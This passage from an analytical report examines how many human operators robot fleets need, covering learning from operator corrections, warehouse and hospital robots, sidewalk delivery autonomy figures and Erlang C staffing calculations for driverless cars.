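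Robots can also request help, using a vision-language model trained on the Floor Operator's decisions. The training treats images from moments when the Floor Operator stopped a robot as positive examples and images from normal operation as negative ones. HELP is therefore partly human-gated and partly robot-gated. The model can learn to repeat the Floor Operator's oversights. If a robot fails while the Floor Operator is busy resetting another, the failure doesn't become a positive example and may end up among the negative ones.

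The ratio is six robots per operator, but the two operators can't easily stand in for each other. If two robots need steering at once, one has to wait even if the Floor Operator is free. If both operators could steer, neither robot would have to wait, but each operator would need the long training and would lose time walking between robots.

### Cutting recordings into useful segments

A robot that has learned to recover from mistakes may fumble several times before it succeeds, and a policy trained on the whole recording learns the fumbles too. HELP therefore uses a vision-language model called VLAC-CUT to divide recordings of the robots' own attempts into four kinds of segment: progress, recovery, idling and actions that lead to failure. Suppose an arm carries a test tube, hesitates, knocks it against the rack, lines it up again and inserts it. VLAC-CUT should keep the carrying, the realignment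 and the insertion, and discard the hesitation and the knock.

To do this, it estimates how complete the task is at each moment, with negative values for states worse than the start. On 3,515 recordings that it had not trained on, VLAC-CUT's average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks true cases above the others, was 96% for improvements but only 39% for setbacks. Although the next-best model reached 22% for setbacks, VLAC-CUT probably still leaves some bad actions in the training data.

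Zhai and colleagues compared HELP with training on the operators' corrections alone. Both versions used the same number of corrections, and HELP added segments from the robots' own attempts. The percentages are success rates:

| Task and round | Corrections | Before the round | Corrections alone | HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, 1 | 201 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Refrigerator, 2 | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
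| Microplate, 1 | 168 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Microplate, 2 | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes, 1 | 352 | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Test tubes, 2 | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Stirrer, 1 | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

On average, HELP raised the success rate by 2.21 times as much and the number of tasks completed per hour by 2.15 times as much. These ratios are the paper's main measure of human efficiency, but they reflect improvement per correction, not hours saved. Both versions used the same two operators and twelve robots, so the comparison doesn't test the division of labour either. Using two people instead of twelve would cut labour by 83%, but only if the robots never had to wait.

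The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per policy. If so, the two versions differed by two successes in the first test-tube round. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from cutting the recordings and how much from having more of them.

### Fleets in which people decide when to step in

In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one person supervised one two-armed robot. The operator took over when necessary, and the policy kept updating during the session. In one task, the robot had to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. The saved recordings contain 21.6 minutes of robot control, and the operator steered for 48 seconds (3.7%) of that time.

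At that rate, one person could in theory do the steering for 27 robots, but the operator also had to watch the robot and confirm the outcome of every attempt. The system discarded attempts that failed or that the operator abandoned, so the 3.7% excludes any help given during them.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of four longer tasks, such as brewing tea or packing shoes. An operator could step in whenever an attempt seemed to need correcting. The policy learned by reinforcement from successes, failures and corrections. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, its average score on the longer tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for HG-DAgger, a human-gated form of imitation learning, and 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. A step completed imperfectly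 or on a second try earned half a point, so these scores are not strict success rates. The results do not show how many operator-hours the training required.

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96-robot study, used human corrections only to prepare the initial policies, a stage that involved up to 16 robots. Adding robots at this stage did not always help, even though each robot collected data for the same length of time. In a stool-assembly task, the success rate was 80% after training with 4 or 8 robots but 63% with 16. The researchers suggest that the operators may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots.

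In the main stage, the operators judged whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the scenes and watched for danger, but made no corrections. With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone into its box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The paper doesn't state how many people this took, but we can estimate it from the fleet's rate of 24 finished attempts a minute. If judging an attempt and resetting the scene took 30 seconds, the offered load would be 12 operators, or one for every eight robots. If it took a minute, the load would be 24, or one for every four.

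On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and faults accounted for only about one of the 31 that were not. Dividing 31 by 24 gives an average pause of 1.3 minutes between attempts, including the reset and any wait for an operator. All 96 robots also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. So a fleet that learns without corrections can still depend heavily on people.

### Rescue value and training value

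An operator's visit has rescue value if it gets a robot working again or prevents damage, and training value if the correction improves the shared policy. The visit with the most rescue value may not be the one with the most training value. For example, Akcin and colleagues' method may leave jammed robots waiting once the fleet has learned from one of them.

The HELP results give a rough idea of a correction's training value. When the policy trained on corrections alone, each one raised the success rate by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points on average, depending on the task and round. A gain of 0.1 points adds one success an hour in a fleet of 100 robots that each make ten attempts an hour, but only about one every eight hours in a fleet of twelve. Training value therefore grows with the size of the fleet, while the rescue value of freeing one robot usually doesn't.

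Suppose two of the 100 robots are stuck. Freeing robot A takes two minutes and doesn't improve the policy. Freeing robot B takes five minutes, and the correction will add one success an hour. Each robot loses a sixth of an attempt for every minute it waits. If the operator helps A first, B loses 0.33 attempts, and the two-minute delay in training loses about 0.03 successes. If the operator helps B first, A loses 0.83 attempts. The operator should help A first, because B's correction will be almost as valuable two minutes later. ARMADA and HELP retrain the policy between rounds, so such a delay usually loses no training value.

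The conflict is sharper when the operator must choose between a quick fix and a useful demonstration. Suppose the operator could free B in one minute without recording anything, or spend five minutes demonstrating the correction. If no other robot is waiting, the fleet loses 0.67 attempts during the extra four minutes, which the better policy makes up in 40 minutes. If ten others are waiting, the fleet loses 7.3 attempts, which takes over seven hours to make up. Operators should therefore demonstrate when the queue is short and make quick fixes when it is long.

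HELP's Floor Operator goes further and deliberately resets scenes to states where the policy often fails. This produces useful corrections, but also more failures. Like C.U.R.'s initial period without resets, it reduces output at first to improve the policy, which suits a laboratory better than a busy warehouse.

A correction's training value also depends on who makes it. When six operators in the 96-robot study packed phones by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. ARMADA sends each request to an idle operator, so the shared policy could learn from the weakest operator. HELP reduces this risk by having a dedicated Teleoperator.

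The 96-robot study avoids much of the conflict by choosing training data after the attempts are over. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. Because the software selects which recordings to emphasise, operators can help whichever robot needs it most. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this search cut the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

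This works only if the fleet has enough successes to learn from. With four robots, the method lowered the success rate for packing phones from 79.2% to 50.8%. The researchers suspect that small fleets don't collect enough varied successes to match their failures. If no robot has completed a step, there is no success to retrieve, so a human demonstration of that step is especially valuable.

### Whether fewer requests mean a better policy

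If robots send fewer requests after retraining, the policy may have improved or the detector may be missing more failures. An invented example with 100 attempts shows how similar the two can look:

| | At the start | Better policy | Worse detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of failures detected | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Requests after real failures | 32 | 16 | 18 |
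| False alarms, at 10% of successes | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Total requests | 38 | 24 | 24 |
| Missed failures | 8 | 4 | 22 |

Requests fall from 38 to 24 in both cases, but the detector misses more than five times as many failures when it has got worse as when the policy has improved. A company can tell the cases apart by checking a random sample of the attempts in which the robot didn't ask for help. In a sample of 20, it should expect about one failure if the policy has improved and about six if the detector has got worse.

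In ARMADA, the success rate rose as the intervention rate fell, so the policy improved. Gu and colleagues warn that their falling intervention rate does not measure how well the robot works alone. The rate could also fall because an operator becomes more willing to let the robot struggle. They therefore tested the final policy separately, in 20 attempts per task without human help. In the 96-robot study, a person judged every attempt, so detecting failures did not depend on an automatic system, but this required 24 judgements a minute.

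False alarms also limit how far requests can fall. Suppose a robot hangs mugs successfully 95% of the time, and FLOAT is as accurate as it was in the two-task comparison. In 100 attempts, FLOAT would raise about 17 false alarms and detect about four failures, so four out of five requests would be unnecessary. Even a policy that never failed would trigger about 18 requests per 100 attempts unless the threshold changed.

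Requests can also fall because the rule for asking has changed. In tests, the learned policy in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* reduced unnecessary alerts, made exploration more efficient, and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse. A company that adopted such a rule could see fewer requests on the first day, before its robots had improved.

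## Robots in warehouses, hospitals and on sidewalks

A warehouse picking arm takes items out of a jumbled pile one at a time. When it gets stuck, an operator can often help just by pointing at the item it should take next, so picking is one of the easiest jobs to support remotely.

### A failed pick and a click

Plus One Robotics sells a system for such arms and calls its operators crew chiefs. *Robots Work, People Rule*, by its employees Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, describes what happens after a failed pick. The system detects the failure and puts a request in a queue. A crew chief opens it in a web browser, looks at the same image the robot has, and clicks on the item that seems best to pick. The arm picks that item and goes back to working alone, and the system stores the request and the answer as training data. This takes five or six seconds, whereas a worker walking to the arm may need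 several minutes.

Suppose an arm makes 600 picks an hour, or one every six seconds. It then misses about one pick while waiting for a remote answer, and 30 if someone has to walk three minutes to reach it. A late answer seldom endangers anyone, because the arm can stand still and the items stay in the pile. If every request takes the same few seconds to answer, the cμ rule reduces to helping the arm whose stoppage costs the most per minute.

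How many robot arms one crew chief can serve depends mainly on how often the arms need help. In a 15-week test at a working site, the system made about 36,000 pick attempts, and about 23,000 of them (64%) led to a request for help. The items looked different from those in the roughly 9,000 images used to train the vision model. The model's average precision was 0.95 on the original test images but 0.58 on the new ones. After retraining on the crew chiefs' answers, it reached 0.82 on the new images and stayed at 0.95 on the original ones. Suay and colleagues don't report how much requests fell as a result.

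At 600 picks an hour and 5.5 seconds per request, a single arm that requests help on 64% of its picks would keep a crew chief busy for 35 minutes an hour. At 5%, one person could in theory serve almost 22 arms. The test site was much slower, at about 340 picks a day, so the 23,000 requests took only about 35 hours of work.

A robot can also ask for help before it fails. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, by Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, describes a robot that calls a remote operator when it has low confidence in its recognition of a part or its estimate of the part's position. This can prevent a failed grasp, but some requests will be for picks that would have succeeded.

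### Amazon's Robin

Robin is an Amazon arm that lifts packages off a conveyor, scans them and puts each one on a small mobile robot, which carries it to a loading dock. According to Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*, software checks Robin's work for mistakes such as a dropped package or two envelopes on one mobile robot. Robin first tries to correct the mistake and calls a person only if it can't. Charles Swan, a software manager at Amazon, says correcting a mistake may take some time, but an unnoticed one could delay a package by a day or two. A missed mistake can therefore cause a much longer delay than a slow response to a call for help, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms.

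Robin is also designed to avoid failures. *Demonstrating large-scale package manipulation via learned metrics of pick success* describes a model, trained on more than 394,000 picks, that predicts how likely each possible grasp is to succeed. Robin then tries the most promising one. This is a progress estimate for a single grasp, used to rank one robot's options rather than to rank robots. The fleet handles up to 5 million packages a day, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean up to 5,000 failures a day.

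Some of the human work behind Robin is not urgent. When the vision system cannot confidently classify a package, it sends the image to a person, who labels it for later training. Nobody has to be on call for this, and a count of live requests would not include it.

Amazon's public figures don't show how often Robin calls for help or how many people respond. Its figures for progress also conflict. Amazon Science reports that the team took six months to halve the number of packages Robin's vision system couldn't pick, while another Amazon page reports that the team doubled the number it could pick. A system that already picks 98 of every 100 packages could halve its failures by picking 99, but it couldn't double its successes.

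### Who a vendor's ratio leaves out

Suay and colleagues want to maximise the number of robots per crew chief, but they don't state a ratio. When a vendor does, the first thing to check is whether it counts floor workers as well as crew chiefs. A crew chief can choose another item on a screen, but someone on the floor has to pick up a dropped box, replace a torn suction cup or peel an address label off a conveyor belt.

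Amazon's robotics technicians walk among its mobile robots wearing vests that the robots can detect. A robot stops if it gets too close to a technician, so a visit to one robot can also delay nearby robots. If a site has 50 robots, one remote operator and four technicians, a vendor could truthfully advertise 50 robots per remote operator, but the site needs one person for every ten robots. In the HELP experiment, counting only the person who steered would also have doubled the ratio, from six robots per person to twelve.

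### Hospital robots that depend on the staff they relieve

Hospital robots carry specimens, medicines and supplies that staff called transporters would otherwise deliver on foot. The robots can drive the route themselves, but someone has to load and unload them, and clean them after some trips. If transporters do this work, each robot trip takes time from the people it is supposed to relieve.

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates this problem using 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. The records don't show what each delivery contained, how urgent it was or how many transporters were on duty, so the researchers had to assume all three.

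In an early version of the simulation, with 98% of missions free of faults, the average number of interventions rose from 23.8 with one robot to 64.0 with six. These figures include only faults. At a 2% fault rate, 23.8 interventions imply about 1,190 missions, and somebody had to load and unload the robot on every one. The early model also assumed that helping robots took none of the transporters' time. In another version with the same assumption, two robots cut the share of late requests from 13.7% to 8.5%.

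Siwek and Świetlicka then added the robots' requests to the transporters' own queue of work. They also raised the number of transporters, because the earlier staff had missed the study's targets for punctuality. With these changes, robots made the service worse:

| Robots | Late requests | Late urgent requests | Staff time spent helping robots, in minutes per 100 beds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.60% | 3.79% | 0 |
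| 1 | 6.83% | 4.21% | 29.4 |
| 2 | 6.98% | 4.62% | 56.4 |
| 4 | 7.42% | 5.44% | 100.1 |

The larger staff explains part of the change, since it left the robots less to improve, but it doesn't explain why they did harm. A likely reason is that the software sends a robot only when every transporter is busy, but a transporter has to load it.

A later version of the model added the time transporters spend walking to each job. Across 24 scenarios, using two robots under the same rule changed the share of late requests by between -0.16 and +1.36 percentage points. The assumed number of lifts had a much larger effect. In one scenario without robots, doubling it from two to four cut the share of late requests from 55% to 3%. The researchers had no real delivery times to check these results against.

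### Forecasting the help before sending the robot

A month later, in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) tested software that forecasts how much help a mission will need before it sends a robot. They again used the Freiburg requests, about 360 a day, with two robots and 8 to 30 transporters on duty, depending on the shift.

When a request arrives, the software simulates assigning it to a transporter and to each idle robot. The simulation includes the time staff would spend walking to the robot, loading, unloading and cleaning it, and the resulting delays to other requests. The software chooses the option with the least predicted lateness across the queue, counting each late minute four times for urgent specimens.

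The researchers compared this rule with several others in 18 sets of conditions. They varied how often staff were busy with other duties and whether the software's information about them was current or ten minutes old. They also varied whether the robots got help from the transporters, from local workers stationed at each of 95 places in the hospital, or from a mixture of the two. In the table, a call is one request for a person to load, unload or clean a robot, and lateness is in weighted minutes per call.

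| Rule for sending robots | Missions per day | Calls per day | Missions begun with no transporter idle | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (transporters only) | 0 | 0 | – | 0.968 |
| Forecast that includes help | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 1.081 |
| Same forecast, but only if staff are idle | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 0.994 |
| At random, about as often as the forecast | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 1.121 |
| Forecast that ignores help | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 1.244 |
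| Whenever staff are idle at both ends and the deadline allows | 40.8 | 100.0 | – | 1.804 |

The percentages cover only the conditions in which transporters did at least some of the helping.

Including help in the forecast cut calls from 16.5 to 6.5 a day and reduced lateness, mainly because the software sent fewer robots. Sending robots at random, at about the same rate, worked almost as well. The gap that remained after adjusting for the slightly different number of missions could be due to chance.

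But the forecast did more than reduce the number of missions. When the researchers limited the forecast that ignores help to the same number of missions, its lateness was 1.170, worse than random. It predicted the greatest benefit from giving urgent specimens to robots while the transporters were busy, but did not account for the robots having to wait for those same transporters. Where transporters did all the helping, 95% of this rule's missions carried specimens and 96% arrived late.

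Even with the better forecast, the software often called people when they were likely to be busy. A robot reduces predicted lateness mostly when the queue is long, which is also when transporters are least likely to be free. Requiring an idle person for both loading and unloading almost halved the calls and cut the time robots spent waiting for people from 36 to 16 minutes a day. Lateness also fell, again mostly because the software sent fewer robots.

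Idle staff alone are not a good enough reason to send a robot. The rule in the last row sent one whenever staff were free at both ends and the robot could meet the deadline, and lateness was almost double that of transporters working alone. The rule did not check whether a person would do the job better.

### Why released staff time overstates relief

Hospitals buy robots to free up staff, so an obvious measure is released time, which is the time a transporter would have spent on a delivery minus the time staff spend helping the robot. With the forecast that includes help, released time averaged 11.9 minutes a day, but only 4.7 where transporters did all the helping. In that case, deliveries and robot support together took as many minutes from the transporters' other duties as deliveries alone did without robots.

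The gap was wider with the forecast that ignores help. Using that forecast freed 30.9 minutes a day on paper, but transporters lost 11.2 more minutes of their other duties than they did without robots. A hospital could therefore report saving half an hour a day while its staff had less time for their other work.

The two measures differ because the timing of the minutes matters. In their earlier paper, Siwek and Świetlicka give the example of a two-minute robot task in the middle of a 20-minute gap. The task leaves 18 free minutes but splits them into two nine-minute periods, each too short for a ten-minute job.

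When local workers helped the robots, transporters lost 55 fewer minutes a day from their other duties, and the local workers lost only 2.3 more in total. But this assumes that someone is stationed at each of the 95 places around the clock. Letting robots leave deliveries in a locker may be cheaper. In separate simulations, this halved the robots' disadvantage compared with using transporters alone.

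Transporters alone still had the lowest average lateness. The forecast rule matched them, within the simulation's uncertainty, when staff were busy with other duties no more than 40% of the time, but its lateness was 23% higher when staff were busy 80% of the time. The rule also assigned fewer than 1% of requests to robots, and the researchers concede that a fleet used so little would hardly justify its cost. Staff in a real hospital may also ignore or postpone calls, which the simulation does not include.

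### Rationing missions as well as help

C.U.R. and the Whittle index take the robots' work as given and decide which robot an operator should help. The hospital software acts earlier, by deciding which missions to start. The request rate in a fleet's offered load is

missions per hour × requests per mission.

Changing the order in which operators help robots does not change either term, unless earlier help prevents later faults. Sending fewer robots reduces the first term, and delivering to a locker reduces the second.

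Rationing missions works best when the need for help is predictable and there is another way to get the work done. Hospital robots meet both conditions, because every mission needs loading and a transporter can make the delivery instead. A warehouse could similarly use predictions of pick success, like Robin's, to send awkward items to human pickers when its crew chiefs are busy. The driverless-taxi company Zoox can limit demand for help by making fewer vehicles available.

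A rule that rations missions can look good simply because it hardly uses the robots. The return on human effort had a similar weakness in the simulated hand task. Siwek and Świetlicka therefore recommend comparing rules at the same number of missions.

### What 99.2% of the distance means

Sidewalk delivery robots usually have no worker nearby to take over. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery service Baemin, announced in December 2026 that its robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. The figure does not come from a study. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) and *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) both report it as a share of distance, although Lee's headline refers to journeys.

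If 99.2% of deliveries needed no help, an operator would step in on one delivery in 125. But a fleet could cover 99.2% of its distance without help and still need an operator on every delivery, for 16 metres of each two-kilometre trip.

The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month on their own, so the remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres. At a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, that would take an operator 14 hours. The total workload depends on how many separate interventions make up this distance. Suppose each one also takes a minute for the operator to connect and understand the situation:

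| Distance driven with help each time | Interventions per month | Operator time per month | Share of a 14-hour day, every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 560 | 23 hours | 6% |
| 5 metres | 11,200 | 201 hours | 48% |

The workload differs by a factor of almost nine, but the share of distance driven autonomously is 99.2% in both cases. This percentage also excludes time spent standing still. A robot stuck against a kerb covers no distance while an operator works out how to free it, so even a long intervention may barely affect the percentage.

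Woowa also says that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the launch in February 2025, and that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The company's other figures suggest that each robot nevertheless needs an operator more often than at launch, because it makes many more deliveries. Monthly distance has grown 125-fold, from 56 to 7,000 kilometres, and the average distance per order has risen by 17%, so monthly deliveries must have grown roughly 107-fold. With an eighth as many interventions per delivery, total monthly interventions would be about 13 times higher, while the fleet has grown only about fivefold, from four robots to just over 20.

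Each robot would therefore need more interventions a month than at the launch, because it makes so many more deliveries. This estimate is rough, since the launch figure may not cover a full month. But it suggests that the number of robots per operator rose mostly because of another change Lee reports. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help.

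The ratio also counts robots that are standing still. At 4 kilometres an hour, 7,000 kilometres takes 1,750 hours of driving, but 20 robots on duty for 14 hours a day are available for 8,400 hours a month. On average, about four of the 20 would be moving at any moment. The ratio counts only remote operators, not the people who load the robots or fetch one that has tipped over.

Companies can also differ in what they count as driving alone. Serve Robotics, an American sidewalk-delivery company, says that trained remote operators can step in when needed for safety. In an early interview reposted in Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots dont require human assist*, Serve's Ali Kashani said that the remote video feed turns off where the robots can drive without supervision and comes back on when they cross intersections. An operator who watches a crossing without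 intervening still spends time on it, even though the robot drives itself the whole way.

BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that Serve has not disclosed how often its production deliveries need remote assistance. Without that rate and the average length of an intervention, outsiders cannot calculate how many robots one operator could support.

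## How many operators a driverless fleet needs: the queueing calculation

A company that knows how often its vehicles need help, and how long each request takes on average, can multiply the two to get the offered load, which is the average number of operators needed at once. It must employ more operators than that, because requests come at random and several can arrive while everyone is busy. Many call centres solve the same problem with the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges in 1917.

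In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each car sends a request every two hours on average, and an operator takes an average of one minute to handle it. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, so the offered load is 500/60, or about 8.33 operators. At least nine operators are needed to keep up, and with only nine, cars would often have to wait.

### From offered load to waiting time

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, that all operators are identical and share one queue, and that every car stays in the queue until an operator is free.

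Let a be the offered load and N the number of operators. Over a long period, the number of open requests must rise from i − 1 to i as often as it falls back. It rises at the request rate and falls at a rate proportional to the number of busy operators. When i is at most N, every open request has an operator, so the share of time with i open requests is a/i times the share with i − 1. These shares are therefore proportional to 1, a, a²/2!, a³/3! and so on.

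Once all N operators are busy, another request cannot make the work go faster, so each further share is a/N times the one before. Together, the shares with everyone busy add up to

T = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a).

A new request has to wait if it arrives when everyone is busy, which has the probability

P(wait) = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T).

With ten operators, a^10/10! is 445 and N/(N − a) is 6, so T is 2,670. The other terms add up to 2,806. The probability of waiting is 2,670/5,476, or 49%.

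The mean wait follows directly:

mean wait = P(wait) × average handling time / (N − a).

Cars that have to wait do so for an average of 60/1.67 = 36 seconds. Since about half of them don't wait at all, the mean over all requests is 18 seconds. The same steps give the other rows of this table, in which an operator costs $30 an hour and a waiting car costs $60 an hour:

| Operators | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Average number of cars waiting | Total cost per hour |
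|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 s | 9.5 | $840 |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 s | 2.4 | $446 |
| 11 | 76% | 30% | 7 s | 0.9 | $386 |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 s | 0.4 | $384 |
| 13 | 64% | 10% | 1.3 s | 0.2 | $401 |
| 14 | 60% | 5% | 0.6 s | 0.1 | $425 |

The tenth operator cuts the mean wait by 50 seconds and the fourteenth by less than one second. Some requests wait much longer than the mean. The probability of waiting longer than a time t is P(wait) × e^(−(N − a) × t / average handling time). With ten operators, 9% of requests, or 46 an hour, wait more than a minute. With twelve, about two an hour do.

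### The cheapest number of operators

Twelve operators cost $360 an hour, and an average of 0.4 waiting cars adds $24, for a total of $384. This is the lowest total, although with eleven operators it is only $2 higher. A thirteenth operator would add $17 an hour to the total, but having only ten would add $62, and having only nine would more than double it. A company that is unsure of its figures should therefore lean towards more operators.

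There is a shortcut that avoids the long sum. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, explain the square-root staffing rule:

N = a + β√a.

If there were always enough operators, the number busy at any moment would vary around a with a standard deviation of √a, so β sets how many standard deviations of spare staff to keep. The best β depends on r, the hourly cost of waiting divided by the hourly cost of an operator. For r below 10, it is approximately

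β = √( r / (1 + r × (√(π/2) − 1)) ).

In the example r is 2, so β is 1.15 and the rule gives 8.33 + 1.15 × 2.89 = 11.7, which rounds up to twelve operators. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* reports that the rule gave the best number of operators, or came within one of it, for call centres ranging from very small to extremely large.

### Why large pools can run at higher utilisation

If the fleet grows to 10,000 cars, the offered load rises tenfold to 83.3, but its square root only about triples, so the rule gives 94 operators, fewer than eight times as many as before. Utilisation rises from 69% to 89%, the chance of waiting stays at 18%, and the mean wait falls to one second. Gans and colleagues give an example with an offered load of 400 in which waiting costs ten times as much as staff. Even then, 434 operators are enough, and they are busy 92% of the time.

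Splitting a pool has the opposite effect. Suppose the company divides its ten operators between two centres of five, each serving half the cars. Utilisation stays at 83%, but the mean wait rises from 18 seconds to 45, because cars can queue at one centre while an operator sits idle at the other. To get the wait back below 18 seconds, each centre needs a sixth operator.

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, estimated how many operators American cities would need if a tenth of driving were driverless. New York has 17 times the traffic of Buffalo but would need only eight times as many operators, 103 compared with 13. Because the number of operators grows more slowly than traffic, they expect separate centres for each company to employ more people in total than a shared system would.

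The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of target. Both figures above allow one request in a thousand to arrive when every operator is busy. If the target is instead a mean wait of 20 seconds among the vehicles that wait, Buffalo needs 35 operators. That mean wait equals the handling time divided by the number of spare operators, so if requests take ten minutes to handle, any city needs 30 spare operators, however few of its vehicles wait.

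The efficiency of a large pool depends on an accurate forecast of requests. For 100,000 cars, the square-root rule gives 867 operators for an offered load of 833, a margin of only 4%. If requests exceed the forecast by 10%, the load rises to 917 and the queue grows without limit. In the fleet of 1,000 cars, with twelve operators, the same error raises the mean wait only from three seconds to six.

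*Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* analyses the case where uncertainty about the request rate outweighs ordinary random variation. The square-root rule is not valid in this case. A company does better to choose the number of operators the way a newsvendor chooses how many papers to stock, by comparing the cost of too many with the cost of too few across the range of likely demand.

### An estimate for the whole United States

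Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the country would need if all its vehicles drove themselves. About 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift, and 17.7 million in that of the night shift. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would make one request per 397 hours of driving and that each request would take an operator five minutes. The offered load is then about 5,310 operators by day and 3,715 by night.

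Goodall's target is that a vehicle needing help should find every operator busy no more often than an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, which allows about one request in 11,000 to wait. Meeting this target takes only about 500 operators more than the combined load of the two shifts. Staff work 12-hour shifts for four days and then have four days off, so Goodall doubled the total to 19,072 operators.

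With the same shift pattern, the invented fleet would need 48 employees to keep twelve operators on duty, if requests came at the same rate day and night. The company would have 83 cars per operator on duty but only 21 per employee. Call centres add further staff to cover breaks, training, meetings and absence, according to Gans and colleagues. Many centres lose over half their employees each year, and hiring and training a replacement can take two or three months.

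Goodall's result depends much more on the request rate than on the target. Tightening the target from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour raised the number of operators by only 6.3%. The rate of one request per 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagements in California. With Waymo's 2017 rate of one per 44 hours, the estimate is 166,328 operators. With a one-minute request every two hours, as in the invented fleet, the offered load alone would require about 717,000 operators on the same shifts.

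Disengagements also differ from requests for help. California's rules count a disengagement when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over. Some test drivers took over when the car had not requested help. A driverless car can also request help choosing a lane without leaving autonomous mode, which would not count as a disengagement. Goodall used disengagements for lack of a better measure and warned that future vehicles might request help more often. The estimate is best used to illustrate the calculation, not to determine how many operators a fleet needs today.

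In Hampshire and colleagues' scenario, one remote operator replaces about 1,480 drivers, based on the driverless miles alone. They report that one operator could replace about 14,840 because they divide all the miles driven by the number of operators, although people still drive 90% of those miles.

Goodall also tested what would happen if an emergency put an extra million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of the night. The load would rise by less than 6%, but the share of requests that wait would jump from one in 11,000 to 57%. The mean wait would be only eight seconds, because so many operators become free every second. This assumes that each vehicle needs help at its usual rate. According to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024), if every vehicle needed a driver at once, all 19,072 operators would be too few for the 147,000 vehicles on the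 road in Boston alone.

### When handling times vary or a request cannot wait

Real handling times may not follow an exponential distribution, which allows times close to zero. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) note in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* that it is unrealistic for an operator to need almost no time.

For small and medium-sized pools, Gans and colleagues give an approximate correction that multiplies the mean wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. If every request takes exactly one minute, c is 0 and the wait with ten operators halves to about 9 seconds. If 90% of requests take 20 seconds and 10% take seven minutes, the average is still one minute, but c² is 4 and the wait rises to about 44 seconds. A company that records only its average handling time cannot distinguish these cases.

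The calculation assumes that requests are independent, which is false when one event causes several of them. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that stops one car after another. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates staffing for requests that arrive in large batches.

Some requests cannot join a queue at all. Hickert and colleagues study driverless cars merging onto a motorway, where a person must be ready to take control within seconds. A car that finds every operator busy has to merge unsupervised. The share of such cars comes from a related formula, Erlang B:

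P(no operator) = (a^N / N!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N / N!).

If all the requests in the invented fleet were of this kind, 12 operators would miss 6% of them. The company would need 19 operators to miss fewer than one in a thousand. It therefore needs seven fewer operators if its cars can stop safely and wait.

Operators who drive vehicles remotely for whole journeys can each cover far fewer of them. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found in simulation that 0.6 operators per vehicle were enough to complete all the tours with almost no delay, but losses rose steeply below that ratio. The fleet of 1,000 cars needs only 0.012 operators per vehicle because most of its cars are driving themselves at any moment.

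### When a car solves its own problem

Callers who hang up on a call centre are usually dissatisfied, but a car may withdraw its request because the problem has resolved itself, such as when the van blocking its lane drives off. Both shorten the queue without an operator doing anything, so Erlang C overstates the wait.

If each waiting car would solve its own problem in an average of one minute, the same time an operator takes, then every open request ends at the same rate whether or not an operator is working on it. The number of open requests therefore varies as it would if every car had its own operator, with an average of 8.33. When there are more open requests than operators, the excess is the number of cars waiting.

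With ten operators, the mean time in the queue falls from 18 seconds to 4, and cars withdraw only 6% of their requests. Even eight operators can now keep up, though cars spend an average of 9 seconds in the queue and withdraw 16% of their requests. At the same prices as before, eight operators are the cheapest choice, costing about $318 an hour, whereas a company that planned with Erlang C would employ twelve.

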